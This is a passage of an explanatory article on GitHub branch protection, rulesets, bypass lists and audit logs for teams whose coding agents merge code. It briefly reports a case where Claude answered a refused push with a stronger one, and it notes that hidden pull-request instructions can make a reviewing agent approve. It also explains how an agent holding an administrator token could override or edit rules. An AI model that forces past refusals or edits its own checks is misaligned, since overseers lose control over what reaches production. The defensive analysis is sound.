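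He acknowledges that an agent reviewing code may miss the same errors that a similar model makes when writing it, and suggests requiring several different models to agree. He also accepts that someone could hide instructions in a pull request to make the reviewing agent approve it, and that nobody has a complete defence against this. That is a serious weakness in a rule meant to protect a branch, because the reviewer has to read text written by whoever wants the change merged.

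The evidence for his claims about human review is thin. The essay presents no new experiment, and it supports the claim that people rubber-stamp agents' code by citing the 2015 Microsoft paper, which predates coding agents. Later findings are mixed. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Zhong and colleagues studied 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Rubber-stamping would take fewer rounds, although some of the extra rounds may come from agents misunderstanding the comments.

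Agents have not yet shown that they can replace those reviewers either. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), a study of 3,109 pull requests, found that 45% merged when only review agents had commented, compared with 68% when only people had. The gap does not measure the quality of the reviews, because people may choose to review the more promising pull requests and a merge does not prove that the code is good. Still, an agent's review alone often fails to get a change to the point where maintainers accept it.

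His argument about scale is stronger, but human approval can scale further than he suggests. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) reports on a two-week project at Anthropic in which Claude wrote the fixes and engineers approved every change, more than 200 a day. The team says none of the changes caused an incident for customers or had to be undone. How closely the engineers read each change is unknown, and they also released risky changes gradually.

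Monperrus's list of goals also leaves out preventing one account from changing `main` alone, which a required review does for a protected branch. A reviewing agent can do this too, but only if the author cannot control its account or its instructions. If one developer starts both the authoring and reviewing agents with the same credentials, a mistake or an intrusion on that developer's computer can affect both the change and its approval. Monperrus wants platforms to give review agents their own signed identities, which would solve part of the problem.

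The two engineers at Bashi AI told Manji that their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the changed lines, such as real data or extreme values. They said that reading the changes alone added little, and one compared it to what a model would do. This distinction is more useful for judging reviews than whether the reviewer is a person or an agent. Manji manages both engineers, and two answers can only illustrate the point. Their answers fit Monperrus's doubts about reading code on a screen, but they also describe useful work that a person can do and that clicking an approval button does not require.

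*Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's merges rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 a day in September, or roughly one every three seconds. A merge queue that locks the whole repository for each merge cannot keep up with this rate, according to @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」*, a Japanese summary of the post. Anthropic has therefore concentrated its automated testing between merge and deployment, and Claude repairs the conflicts that result. The engineers who built the new system review what each change is meant to do and no longer read it line by line.

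The Claude Code team still tests each change in a merge queue before it reaches `main`, but varies the number of human approvals it requires. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」* describes a classifier that sorts changes by risk. Low-risk changes need no human approval if the automated reviews and security checks pass, medium-risk changes need one approval, and high-risk changes need two. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by over 40%.

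These are a company's figures about its own product. The team also expanded automated review, gradual release and quick rollback, so the fall in undone changes cannot be credited to the approval rule alone. The figures for undone changes also include only problems that somebody noticed. Few other teams face the same volume. GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026) reports that code pushes on its platform rose 50% in a year, far less than Anthropic's tenfold increase in a few months. GitLab sells tools for this problem, so it has no reason to understate the increase.

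When tests run before the merge, anyone who copies `main` gets code that passed them. Moving the tests after the merge means that `main` can contain broken commits, so the protection has to sit at the point of deployment. Manji says that a team that tests later also has to collect its evidence there. On GitHub, a team could add this protection by deploying only from a separate release branch with its own required checks and approvals, and by blocking its agents from pushing directly to that branch.

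## Rulesets and their bypass lists

To let a few people push to a release branch while blocking agents, a repository needs rules that treat accounts differently. A GitHub ruleset does this through its bypass list, which names the accounts that may ignore its rules. GitHub's *Automatically migrate branch protection rules to repository rulesets* (2026) describes rulesets as "the foundation for repository governance" and introduces a button that converts a classic rule into a ruleset.

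A ruleset is a named list of rules that applies to chosen branches, chosen tags or every push. A tag is a fixed name for one commit, and projects often use tags to mark releases.

### How rulesets combine

Only one classic rule applies to a branch at a time, but several rulesets can. A repository can have up to 75 rulesets, and its organization can have 75 more. According to GitHub's *About rulesets*, GitHub combines the rules from every ruleset that covers a branch and from the classic rule, if there is one. If two of them set the same rule differently, the stricter version applies.

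In GitHub's example, a ruleset requires signed commits and three approvals on a branch. A signed commit carries a cryptographic signature that GitHub can check against the signer's key. A classic rule for the same branch requires two approvals and a linear history, meaning no merge commits. A pull request into that branch therefore needs signed commits, a linear history and three approvals.

Because the stricter version of a rule applies, adding a ruleset never loosens a branch's protection, whereas adding a classic rule or a GitLab rule can. An account can bypass a GitHub ruleset only if it is on the bypass list or has permission to edit the ruleset.

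Organization owners can apply one ruleset to many repositories, and GitHub's *Managing code rulesets for repositories in your enterprise* describes the same power for owners of an enterprise, an account that groups several organizations. A repository's administrators can add their own rules but cannot edit those set at the organization or enterprise level. An organization's ruleset therefore binds an agent that has only a repository administrator's token, unless somebody adds the agent to the ruleset's bypass list. GitHub also suggests labelling the repositories where its own coding agent works and applying an extra ruleset to them, such as one that requires security scan results.

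Enterprise customers can set a ruleset's status to "Evaluate" before they enforce it. GitHub then logs the pushes and merges that the ruleset would have blocked, but doesn't block them. *GitHub Branch Protection Rules vs. Rulesets* (Kaschimer, 2026) recommends doing this for one to two weeks to find any forgotten release scripts that the ruleset would break.

Several rulesets on one branch can be hard to keep track of. During the public beta in 2023, a user in *Repository Rules Public Beta Feedback* asked to see, while editing one ruleset, what the others already imposed. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for rules* describes a request that returns every active ruleset rule on a branch, whatever level it was configured at, and needs only read permission. Before trying to push, an agent can use this request to learn that `main` requires a pull request. GitHub also added a field that shows whether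 the account making a request can bypass a ruleset. A team could check that field before letting an agent use the account.

### Whether administrators are exempt

Administrators bypass classic required reviews and status checks by default, but not the block on force pushes. Kaschimer, a consultant, incorrectly writes that they bypass every classic rule.

Rulesets do not exempt administrators by default. GitHub's documentation lists them among the accounts eligible for a bypass list, which implies they are not already exempt. A repository administrator can still edit the repository's ruleset, including its bypass list, so the default protects more against careless pushes than against deliberate changes.

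Using GitHub's button to convert a branch protection rule into a ruleset may change whether administrators are exempt. GitHub's announcement lists required reviews, status checks and push restrictions among the settings that the conversion carries over, but does not mention the administrators' exemption. If the new ruleset has an empty bypass list, administrators lose an exemption that their release process may depend on. If the conversion adds them to the list, an agent using an administrator's account can still bypass the rules. Whoever converts a rule should check the bypass list afterwards.

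### Who can be on the list

GitHub's *Creating rulesets for a repository* lists roles with write access or higher, teams, GitHub Apps and Dependabot, which updates a project's dependencies, as eligible for a bypass list. The API schema *RepositoryRulesetBypassActor* also includes deploy keys. In May 2026, GitHub added individual users. Before that, administrators had to create a team or role to let one person or service account bypass a ruleset.

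| Entry on the list | Who can bypass the ruleset | What to check when agents have access |
|---|---|---|
| A role | Everyone with that role | An entry for the write role includes every agent account with write access |
| A team | Every member | Accounts that join the team later get the bypass too |
| A GitHub App | Any program using the app's own token | Several agents may share one app |
| Deploy keys | Apparently anyone with a deploy key that can write to the repository | The entry does not name a particular key |
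| A single user | That account | Only a repository's own rulesets accept this entry |

The bypass entry for deploy keys is broad because the API expects its identifier to be empty, whereas an entry for an app or team has a number. This implies that an administrator cannot exempt one deploy key without exempting the rest. If a repository has given one key to a release server and another to an agent, the entry would let both through.

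A bypass entry covers every rule in its ruleset, whichever files a change touches. The developers of Foreman, an open-source tool for managing servers, moved four core repositories from classic rules to rulesets so that release owners could bypass the rules. According to *Converted GitHub branch protection to rulesets*, release owners need this for jobs such as changing the version number after creating a release branch. That job changes one small file, but if the ruleset also requires reviews and tests, a release owner can skip those for any change.

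Administrators can narrow an exception by splitting rules into separate rulesets. For example, if an agent needs to skip a rule about the wording of commit messages, that rule can go in its own ruleset with the agent on its bypass list. The agent must still meet the review and test requirements in another ruleset. If all the rules were in one ruleset, the same bypass entry would let the agent skip them all.

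### "Always allow" and "For pull requests only"

Each entry also has a mode. With "Always allow", the account can push directly to the branch and merge pull requests that do not meet the rules. GitHub (2023) introduced a narrower mode, "For pull requests only", in which the account must open a pull request before it can bypass any rules. Deploy keys cannot use this mode.

The "For pull requests only" bypass mode lets an account open a pull request and merge it immediately, even with no approval and a failing test. The pull request still shows the changes, the missing approvals and the account that merged it. Kaschimer recommends this mode for organization owners because it preserves that trail. For an agent, it is better than direct pushes because a colleague can find the change and undo it, but nobody has to read the code before it reaches `main`.

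### Exemptions

In September 2025, GitHub added a third mode, "Exempt". According to GitHub's *Setting ruleset bypasses for repository migrations*, with "Always allow" GitHub still evaluates the ruleset and prompts the account to bypass it, but with "Exempt" it does neither.

GitHub compares an ordinary bypass to breaking the glass on an alarm, because the account has to act explicitly and the bypass shows prominently in the audit records. The comparison fits a person merging on the website, who sees a prompt and can reconsider. GitHub does not explain what the prompt consists of when a program pushes through Git, and an agent could answer one without asking anyone. For agents, the audit record therefore distinguishes an ordinary bypass more dependably than the prompt does.

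GitHub's Rule Insights page marks each action as a pass, a fail or a bypass. A team could filter the page by account to find every bypass by its agent's app in the past week and read those changes. GitHub does not evaluate an exempt app against the ruleset, so the page presumably lists no bypasses for it. The app's commits still appear on the branch, but somebody would have to work out which of them broke a rule.

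Exemptions are useful for some rules that depend on the bypass list. The "Restrict updates" rule lets only accounts that can bypass the ruleset push to a branch, so the bypass list becomes a list of permitted pushers, who bypass the rule routinely. Under "Always allow", each of their pushes would produce a warning, making it harder to notice a bypass that mattered. GitHub says it added the exemption mode partly to match the older "Restrict who can push" setting. Using exemptions this way is reasonable if the ruleset contains only that restriction and the review requirements are in another ruleset.

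GitHub also uses an exemption when it imports repositories. Its importer pushes many branches at once, and checking them all against an organization's rulesets can take so long that the import fails. GitHub considers this exemption safe to leave in place because it applies only to the importer's own pushes and no ordinary account can use it. An exemption for an agent's app is much wider because it applies to whatever the app pushes.

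### Two rulesets and a classic rule

Suppose the online shop now belongs to an organization, and a coding agent works on its repository through its own GitHub App, which can write code and merge pull requests. Three sets of rules cover `main`.

| Name | Kind | Rules | Can the app bypass it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Organization ruleset | A pull request with one approval; no force pushes | No |
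| Shop | Repository ruleset | A pull request with two approvals; `test` must pass | Yes, always |
| Old rule | Classic rule | `build` must pass; no force pushes or deletion | No |

A colleague with the write role has to meet all the rules, so a merge needs two approvals and both checks. The app's bypass entry exempts it only from the Shop ruleset. Company still requires one approval, and the classic rule still requires `build`. In the table, a colleague gives any approval on the app's pull requests, and the account in each column asks GitHub to make the change.

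| Attempted change to `main` | The app | A colleague with the write role |
|---|---|---|
| Push an untested commit directly | Refused by Company and the classic rule | Refused |
| Force push | Refused by Company and the classic rule | Refused |
| Merge with no approval, both checks passed | Refused by Company | Refused by Company and Shop |
| Merge with one approval, `build` passed, `test` failed | Succeeds | Refused by Shop |
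| Merge with one approval, `test` passed, `build` failed | Refused by the classic rule | Refused by Shop and the classic rule |
| Merge with two approvals, both checks passed | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The bypass changes only one of these results, by letting the app merge a change that one colleague has approved but that fails `test`. Although the entry's mode is "Always allow", the app cannot push directly, because Company requires a pull request.

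Suppose the app's merges keep being refused, so an organization owner adds it to Company's bypass list as well. Only the classic rule then applies to the app. It can merge without approval, or push a commit directly if `build` has already passed on that commit. It still cannot force push, because classic rules block that by default.

Removing the classic rule would then leave the app with no rules to follow. Kaschimer advises teams to drop classic rules once their rulesets work, because running both makes it hard to tell which one is blocking a merge. That is good advice for the colleagues in this example, who would still need two approvals and a passing `test`. The `build` requirement and the ban on deletion would go, but GitHub doesn't allow anyone to delete a repository's default branch, here `main`. The app, however, could then force push to `main`. Before deleting a classic rule, a team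 therefore needs to check which rules would still apply to each account on a bypass list.

Mintlify, which hosts software documentation, has an app that proposes and merges changes in its customers' repositories. According to its setup guide, the app needs a bypass entry on every ruleset covering the branch, at both the organization and repository level. If one is missing, the app can open a pull request but not merge it.

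The guide tells customers to choose the "Always" bypass mode. "For pull requests only" ought to be enough, since the app's automations open pull requests, and the guide gives no reason for the wider mode. Choosing "Always" also lets the app push to the branch without a pull request. The guide recommends checking afterwards that pull requests from people still need an approval and passing tests, but this check does not cover what the app can now do.

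### GitHub's own agent on the list

When GitHub built Copilot cloud agent, then called Copilot coding agent, the agent could not sign its commits. GitHub disabled it in any repository with a rule it could not meet, including repositories that required signed commits.

*GitHub Copilot and Signed Commits*, a developer's post from June 2025, concluded that it was "time to relax the commit signing requirement". Doing so would have dropped the requirement for people as well. In November 2025, GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* described an alternative, in which administrators could add the agent to the bypass list of chosen rulesets and keep the rules for everyone else.

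Adding one agent to a ruleset's bypass list is better than removing a rule for everyone, provided that the ruleset contains little else. If the ruleset only requires signed commits, the agent can push unsigned commits but is still subject to reviews required elsewhere. If an administrator adds Copilot to the bypass list of a ruleset that also requires reviews and tests, Copilot can bypass those too.

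The wider entry does less harm with Copilot than with most agents, because GitHub separately stops Copilot from pushing to the default branch and from merging pull requests. A person has to merge its pull requests and must still meet the rules unless they can bypass them too. Another vendor's app has no such built-in limit. If it has write access to the code and is on the bypass list of a ruleset that requires reviews, it can merge its own work unless another rule stops it.

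The exception for signing may not have solved the whole problem either. GitHub checks the signature of every commit that a push or merge adds to a branch requiring signatures, so a developer who merged Copilot's unsigned commits into such a branch could have been blocked by the same rule the agent had bypassed on its own branch. A team in that position might have added the developers to the bypass list too, extending the exception from one agent to most of the team.

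By April 2026, Copilot cloud agent signed every commit and could work in repositories that require signatures, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026). Administrators who had put the agent on a bypass list because it could not sign commits can now remove it, but the announcement does not mention existing entries. An entry stays on the list until somebody removes it, and it also covers any rule that an administrator later adds to the same ruleset. An exception made for signatures in 2025 could therefore exempt the agent from a security scan added in 2026.

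There may still be a reason to exempt Copilot from other rules. GitHub's guide for companies preparing to use the agent warns that Copilot may be unable to follow some rules on commit metadata, such as the commit's message or its author's email address. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) explains that Copilot is the author of its commits and the person who gave it the task is a co-author. A rule that accepts only company email addresses for authors could therefore reject Copilot's commits.

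Letting the agent bypass such a rule removes little protection. GitHub describes metadata rules as a way to keep commits consistent and warns against using them in place of code review. A company could also avoid the bypass by changing the rule to accept Copilot's address. Developers could then use that address too, since they can set the author's address on their own computers, but the rule never reliably proved who wrote a commit.

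The case for keeping Copilot on a bypass list is therefore much weaker than it was in 2025. A separate ruleset for metadata can reasonably let the agent bypass it. An old entry on a ruleset that also requires signatures, reviews or tests is no longer justified, and it is safer to remove it and see whether any of the agent's work fails.

### Push rules and delegated bypass

The rules described so far protect particular branches, so an agent can still push anything to its own working branch, including a change to the workflow that will test its pull request. GitHub's *Push Rules are now generally available, and updates to custom properties* (2024) announced rulesets that apply to every push, whichever branch it goes to. They can reject commits based on the path, path length, extension or size of the changed files.

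GitHub's example is a rule against changes to `.github/workflows/`. With this rule, the server rejects an agent's push if it contains an edited workflow, before any pull request exists. A code owner's approval controls only whether the edit can merge, and by then the edited workflow may already have run on the pull request.

Push rules also cover every fork, which is a copy of the repository under another account. Only accounts that can bypass the rules in the original repository can bypass them in a fork, even though the fork's owner has administrator powers over the copy. Push rules are unavailable for public repositories, so most open-source projects have to rely on code owners instead.

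A ban on changing workflow files would also stop the colleague who maintains them. An administrator could put that colleague on the bypass list, but the colleague could then change any protected file at any time. Delegated bypass instead lets people request one exception at a time. GitHub's *Push rule delegated bypass and custom property regex support are generally available* (2025) announced its general release.

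GitHub's *Managing rulesets for repositories in your organization* describes how rulesets work. Suppose the shop's coding agent needs to change a workflow, and GitHub rejects the push.

1. The agent's account, or a developer using it, asks for permission to push the commit.
2. GitHub emails everyone on the ruleset's bypass list a link to the request.
3. Someone on the list reads the change and approves or denies it. After seven days without a decision, the request expires.
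4. If they approve, the agent can push the commit. If they deny it, the agent has to take the workflow change out before pushing again.

Members of the bypass list decide on other people's bypass requests, and they can also bypass the push rules themselves. If an agent uses a member's account, it can push without a request or anyone else's approval. An agent's own account should therefore stay off the list, so that its requests have to go to somebody else.

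An account with a standing entry on the bypass list can choose to bypass the ruleset on any future push, whereas an approved request covers a particular change, and GitHub records which account asked and the outcome. Requests are therefore better for an agent that occasionally needs to touch a restricted file. If the agent needs to do so several times a day, the people on the list will get frequent emails and may start approving requests without reading them. The team then has to decide whether to narrow the restriction or give the agent different work.

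GitHub's documentation describes delegated bypass for push rules but not for branch rules. In April 2025 GitHub began a preview that extends it to deleting a repository or changing who can see it. An account could then ask to delete the shop's repository, but someone else would have to approve the request first. For a required review or status check, administrators still have to choose between no bypass and a standing bypass.

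## What administrators can override and what they can change

When a required review or status check blocks a merge, a repository administrator can usually get past it. Developers call this "admin bypass", a phrase that covers three powers: being exempt from a rule by default, overriding a rule that still binds everyone else, and changing the rule. An agent using an administrator's unrestricted token has all three powers.

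Suppose the online shop protects `main` with a classic rule that requires one approval and a passing `test` check. By default, these requirements do not apply to the shop's administrators. An administrator who merges the new delivery charge without an approval is overriding the rule, because a colleague with the write role would still need an approval. If the administrator removes the approval requirement instead, the colleague can also merge without an approval until somebody restores the requirement.

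| Power | Who has it on GitHub | What record it leaves | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default exemption | Under classic rules, administrators and custom roles with the bypass permission | None until somebody uses it | The option "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" |
| Override | Under classic rules, the same accounts; under rulesets, accounts on the bypass list | An override entry in the audit log, or a bypass on the Rule Insights page | The same option for a classic rule; removal from the bypass list for a ruleset |
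| Rule change | Administrators and custom roles with permission to edit rules; for an organization's rulesets, its owners and people they authorize | Audit log entries for the changed settings; for rulesets, also a history of versions | Nothing in the rule itself; only a smaller role, a narrower token or a rule set at a higher level |

### The option that binds administrators

If an administrator ticks "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" in the shop's classic rule, administrators can no longer override the required approval and passing test. GitHub then blocks an agent with an administrator's token from merging without an approval, just as it blocks the colleague with the write role.

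The option covers only the settings above it on the page. The setting that restricts who can push to a branch is below it, and GitHub states that people and apps with admin permissions can always push to a branch restricted this way. Reserving `main` for a release account therefore does not keep administrators out. If the rule also requires pull requests and the team has ticked the option, administrators still have to open a pull request.

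Until August 2022, only administrators could bypass a classic rule. GitHub then created a separate "Bypass branch protections" permission for custom roles, because an account that needs to bypass a rule may not need the admin role's other permissions. With this permission, a release account can merge despite a failing check without being able to edit the rule. The "Push commits to protected branches" permission lets an account push, but the rule's requirements still apply and can block the push.

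Ticking the option also binds custom roles with the bypass permission, so a team should first check whether any release process depends on one.

The option does not affect the third power. It is a setting in the rule, so every repository administrator, and anyone whose custom role has the "edit repository rules" permission, can untick it. When an agent has an administrator's token, the option stops a careless merge, but the agent could respond to the refusal by editing the rule. In the second incident that Karakun's developer described, Claude followed a refused push with a stronger one, so a refusal does not reliably make an agent stop and ask.

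### Rules that repository administrators cannot edit

Repository administrators cannot change an organization's ruleset. According to GitHub, only organization owners and people with the "Manage organization ref update rules and rulesets" permission can edit, disable or delete it.

Classic rules exist only in individual repositories, but an enterprise can restrict who edits them. An older edition of GitHub's *Audit log events for your enterprise* describes a policy that lets only enterprise owners update protected branches. If the enterprise sets no policy, each organization's owners choose whether to allow changes.

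In a company with hundreds of repositories, moving the rules up to the organization level can reduce the number of accounts that can change them from hundreds to a handful. This helps much less in a small organization, where a repository's administrator is often also an organization owner and may use one classic token for both roles. An agent with that token can also edit the organization's rulesets. A repository under a personal account has no organization above it, so its owner can still change the rules whatever settings they choose.

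Repository administrators also keep their other permissions under an organization's branch rules. They can still give other accounts access to the repository and, if the organization permits it, delete the repository.

### Confirming identity

GitHub's website asks signed-in users to confirm their identity, for example with a password or a code, before certain sensitive actions. This gives some protection against a stranger at an unlocked computer, and it makes the account's owner pause.

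A program that uses a token gets no such request. GitHub checks that the token is valid and that its permissions cover the action, then carries it out. An agent with an administrator's broad token can therefore edit a protection rule without the administrator present.

For tokens, the nearest substitute for a confirmation prompt is a limit set in advance, such as a fine-grained token without permission for repository administration. Unlike a prompt, which an administrator can confirm in an emergency, the limit always applies, so the administrator has to use a different credential when a rule needs changing.

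### What the audit log records

DagsHub's *Audited actions*, which reproduces GitHub's documentation, lists audit log events for an administrator overriding a branch protection requirement and for a rejected attempt to update a branch. It also lists separate events for changes to required reviews, status checks, code owners' reviews, the dismissal of stale approvals and whether a rule is enforced on administrators.

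These events can trigger automatic alerts. Datadog's *GitHub a branch protection requirement was overridden by a repository administrator* describes a monitoring rule that classifies an override as possible "defense evasion", a category from a public catalogue of attackers' methods. An administrator who merges an urgent fix produces the same entry, so somebody has to investigate.

*GitHub Audit logs queries*, from the security monitoring company Panther, warns that the log records the bypass but does not explicitly record what the account did during it. Panther suggests searching for everything else the same account did at about the same time. For a person, this might turn up one merge and a comment, but an agent can do dozens of things in a few minutes, and a person may be using the account too.

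GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists fields that can help distinguish an agent's requests from a developer's, including the account, the type of programmatic access, the token's identifier and the program that sent the request. A team that gives its agent a separate token can use the identifier to find the agent's requests, even under a shared account. If the developer and the agent both use `gh` with the same login, these fields may be identical. Entries for opening a pull request and submitting a review also have a field that shows whether the account is an AI agent, but the documented fields for a merge do not include it.

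The log can also contain mistakes. GitHub's *False-alert flags will appear in audit logs due to a bug* (2023) explains that GitHub wrongly recorded overrides and update rejections between 6 and 11 January 2023. GitHub's policy is not to delete security log events, so it marked the entries as false alerts and left them in place.

GitHub keeps the audit log for 180 days, as Farrag and Saber note in *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), a study of the documentation for coding agents. Entries for Git operations such as pushes last only seven days, and only Enterprise Cloud customers can retrieve them, through the API. A team that wants to investigate an override a year later needs its own copy of the log.

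An alert for overrides can miss a rule change. If somebody removes the approval requirement and then merges, the merge breaks no rule, so GitHub has no override to record. The log should contain an ordinary merge and an entry for the changed setting. Teams therefore need alerts for both overrides and rule changes, and a rule change soon after a rejected push from the same account deserves particular attention.

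GitHub keeps a history of ruleset changes over the last 180 days, and administrators can compare versions and restore an earlier one. They can also download a version as a file, but the file leaves out the bypass list, so it doesn't show who could bypass the rules at that time.

### When an override is justified

Overrides are most useful when a rule prevents a repair. Suppose the shop's checkout stops working while the service that runs `test` is also down. The check can't report a result, so nobody can merge the fix, even with approvals. An override lets an administrator merge that one fix and leaves the rule in force for every other pull request.

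A project with one maintainer can never meet a review requirement without outside help, because GitHub does not let people approve their own pull requests. The documentation for Scorecard, an Open Source Security Foundation tool that automatically grades a repository's security, says that required review is not feasible for projects with few active participants. It also says that a team may have to suspend its rules and rewrite a branch's history when an old commit contains illegal material.

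The main argument against letting administrators override the rules is that they do it for convenience as well as in emergencies. Overriding is quicker than waiting for a reviewer, and each harmless override makes the next one easier to justify. The power is also needed for only a few hours a year but is always available, including to anyone who steals an administrator's token.

That argument is stronger for agents. An administrator who overrides a failing check can find out whether the testing service is down. An agent told to publish a fix may know only that the check failed, so it could override the check even when the fix is wrong.

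Forbidding overrides altogether also has a drawback. If a team ticks "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" and provides no other way around the rule, an administrator who has to act in an emergency has to change the rule itself. That lifts the requirement for everyone until someone restores it, which the administrator may forget to do.

A written emergency procedure is the easiest compromise. Under it, named people may override, they open an issue with the reason, and a colleague reviews the merged change the next working day. The team can then compare the override entries in the audit log with the issues and ask about any override that has none. No technical control makes people or agents follow the procedure, so it helps a team notice misuse afterward but doesn't prevent it.

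A team can use a separate emergency account to keep bypass power out of the accounts that people and agents use every day. The team puts its requirements in a ruleset and lists only the emergency account as able to bypass it, preferably in the mode that still requires a pull request. Nobody uses the account for ordinary work, so any activity on it is worth reviewing. At least two people need access to the account, but they should avoid logging in to it with `gh` on a computer where an agent runs, because the stored token would give the agent the same bypass power.

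GitHub offers delegated approval for push rules but not for required reviews and checks. A team can approximate it for reviews and checks by using an organization ruleset and requiring repository administrators to ask an organization owner for a temporary entry on the bypass list. This brings in a second person but is slow at night, and the owner has to remember to remove the entry.

For a team whose agents use its developers' computers, the emergency account is the best of these options because it still works when somebody ignores the procedure. A sole maintainer can use one too, although there is nobody else to check what it does. A sole maintainer can also require pull requests and passing tests but no approval, which removes the most common reason to override the rules.

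### What SLSA and Scorecard ask of administrators

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), also from the Open Source Security Foundation, is a framework for showing how much control an organization has over the software it produces. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels for source code. Level 1 requires version control, level 2 a complete and unaltered history, and level 3 continuous enforcement of the organization's own rules. At level 4, two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected branch, including changes made during the review.

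Level 4 makes no exception for administrators. A classic rule that requires an approval but keeps the default administrator exemption does not meet Level 4, because one administrator can merge alone.

SLSA also requires what it calls continuity. An organization that claims to test every change to `main` has to show that the rule has applied without a break since a particular commit. If an administrator disables the shop's required test at noon, merges a fix and restores the rule ten minutes later, the continuous record starts again after the fix. SLSA does not forbid this, but the organization can no longer claim that it has tested every change since the original commit. Bashi AI switched its requirement for up-to-date branches on and off during Manji's study, and the record for that rule would reset each time somebody merged while it was off.

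Under SLSA, an organization may remove content from a branch's history only to meet legal or privacy obligations, and it must document the procedure. SLSA also recommends that the hosting platform require an administrator and at least one other trusted person to start a removal, which is one of the most destructive things an administrator can do.

Agents fit awkwardly into SLSA's roles. SLSA defines an administrator as a human, and it lets an organization give a "trusted robot", such as Dependabot, a permanent exception to a rule if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent that runs on a developer's laptop with the developer's token is not human, and it can hardly meet the condition for a trusted robot, because the developer controls both its account and its instructions. SLSA doesn't currently forbid personal access tokens, but it lists a ban on them, as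 protection against theft, among ideas for the future.

Scorecard's branch protection check scores repositories out of 10 in tiers, and a repository has to meet every requirement in one tier before it can earn points in the next. In an older edition of Scorecard's documentation, the lowest tier, worth three points, required a repository to block force pushes and branch deletion and to apply its review rules to administrators. Requiring two reviewers was part of the fourth tier.

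Scorecard needs an administrator's token to check whether the rules bind administrators. Without one, it skips that requirement, so a repository can earn the first three points in an outsider's scan even if its administrators merge their own work without anyone else's approval.

*Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (Hegewald and Beyer, 2025) reports Scorecard results for 3,248 research projects on GitHub, most of which had passed a software journal's peer review. On branch protection, 69.6% scored zero and 0.1% got full marks. Only 27% blocked force pushes and deletion, and 15.1% required at least one approval. Many of the projects were archived or inactive, so some had little need for protection. The scans covered other people's repositories and presumably ran without administrators' tokens, so the scores are weak evidence of how many projects apply the rules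 to administrators.

### How many safeguards are optional

Farrag and Saber examined how far a team can rely on the safeguards that vendors describe for coding agents. They collected the documentation for four agents (GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), GitHub's pages on controls such as branch protection, and 18 policy documents from seven companies. The collection dates from 16 August 2026 and has 121 items, 107 of them distinct. Scripts picked out sentences about who may act and whose approval is needed, and the researchers themselves read and classified the documents.

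They listed 18 mechanisms for checking an agent's work, from plan approval to deployment. They counted 15 as enforcing, meaning that the product does not continue until the check has happened. For 13 of those, the vendor's own documentation describes a check that a user can turn on, turn off or get permission to bypass.

One of the two exceptions is GitHub's rule that Copilot cloud agent cannot approve or merge its own pull requests. The documentation in the collection describes no way to turn this rule off, although another GitHub page describes a Copilot session that merges a pull request on a user's instruction once the repository's rules allow it. The other is Devin's prompt for a person to approve every deployment through its hosting feature.

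The proportion is more reliable than the exact count. A second person classified 12 of the 18 mechanisms without seeing the first classification, and the two agreed on 23 of 25 decisions about whether a mechanism enforces a check and who performs it. Nobody independently repeated the classification of mechanisms as optional or not. The total includes four mechanisms that apply only while a user runs the agent in a particular mode. Without them, nine of 11 would be optional. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it covers what vendors document, so it can't show how many teams switch the safeguards on.

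The count of 13 also combines safeguards that are optional in different ways, so it is not the number that an administrator can override. A required review takes effect only once an administrator configures it, while GitHub's approval step for workflows on Copilot's pull requests is on by default and an administrator can turn it off.

Five classic branch protection requirements bind administrators only if somebody has also turned on the option that ends their exemption: approvals, approval by someone other than the last person to push, dismissal of stale approvals, code owners' reviews and status checks. Administrators also appear to be able to bypass GitHub's required approval before a deployment by default, though Farrag and Saber inferred this from GitHub's instructions for preventing it. A team that moves its main safeguard from the merge to the deployment should check that setting too.

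## What protection remains when an agent uses a person's account

Agents on developers' computers usually work through the developers' own accounts. A branch's rules can then stop an agent only where they would also stop the developer. The remaining protection depends mainly on the developer's role and on who can edit the rules.

### One account with two users

The argument runs in four steps:

1. GitHub accepts or refuses a request according to the account that makes it, the rules on the branch, and the state of the change, such as its approvals and test results.
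2. An agent on a developer's computer uses the developer's credential, so GitHub treats its requests as the developer's.
3. GitHub therefore gives the same answer to the same request, whether the developer or the agent composed it.
4. Any server rule that stops the agent also stops the developer, and any bypass that the developer has, the agent has too.

Suppose the online shop's developer is a repository administrator, and a classic rule on `main` requires one approval, which the pull request for the delivery charge lacks. GitHub applies the rule the same way whether the developer tries to merge on the website or the agent tries through `gh` with the developer's account. By default it allows the merge, because administrators are exempt. If "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" is selected, it blocks the merge. The audit log may record which program sent the request, but GitHub documents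 no branch rule that uses this information.

A rule against direct pushes would therefore have stopped the agent, but it would also have ended the quick pushes to `main` that Karakun's developer valued. That is a small inconvenience for a team that already works through pull requests but a daily nuisance for someone who works alone, which helps explain why so many personal repositories have no protection.

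Letting a developer bypass a ruleset removes its protection as well as its inconvenience. In *Other Experiments*, a tutorial exercise from Definitely Not AWS Workshops, the reader has a ruleset that requires a pull request for `main` and has an empty bypass list. The reader adds the organization administrator role to the list, commits a small change and pushes it directly, and GitHub accepts the push. GitHub would also accept the push if an agent ran the same command on the same computer.

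Limiting a bypass entry to one person instead of a whole role excludes that person's colleagues, but not an agent using that person's account. The exemption mode is a worse choice for a shared account, because an exempt developer's agent could repeatedly push unreviewed code without leaving any bypass record. GitHub records ordinary bypasses, but the developer has to remember which ones they made themselves.

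### What each role leaves protected

The table below shows what GitHub blocks for an agent that uses a person's account. The example uses a non-default branch, `release`, in an organization's repository because GitHub never lets anyone delete the default branch. In all three set-ups, the rules require a pull request with one approval and block force pushes and deletion. The agent's credential can do everything the account can.

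| Set-up | Whose account | Force push | Delete the branch | Merge with no approval | Approve a colleague's change | Change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
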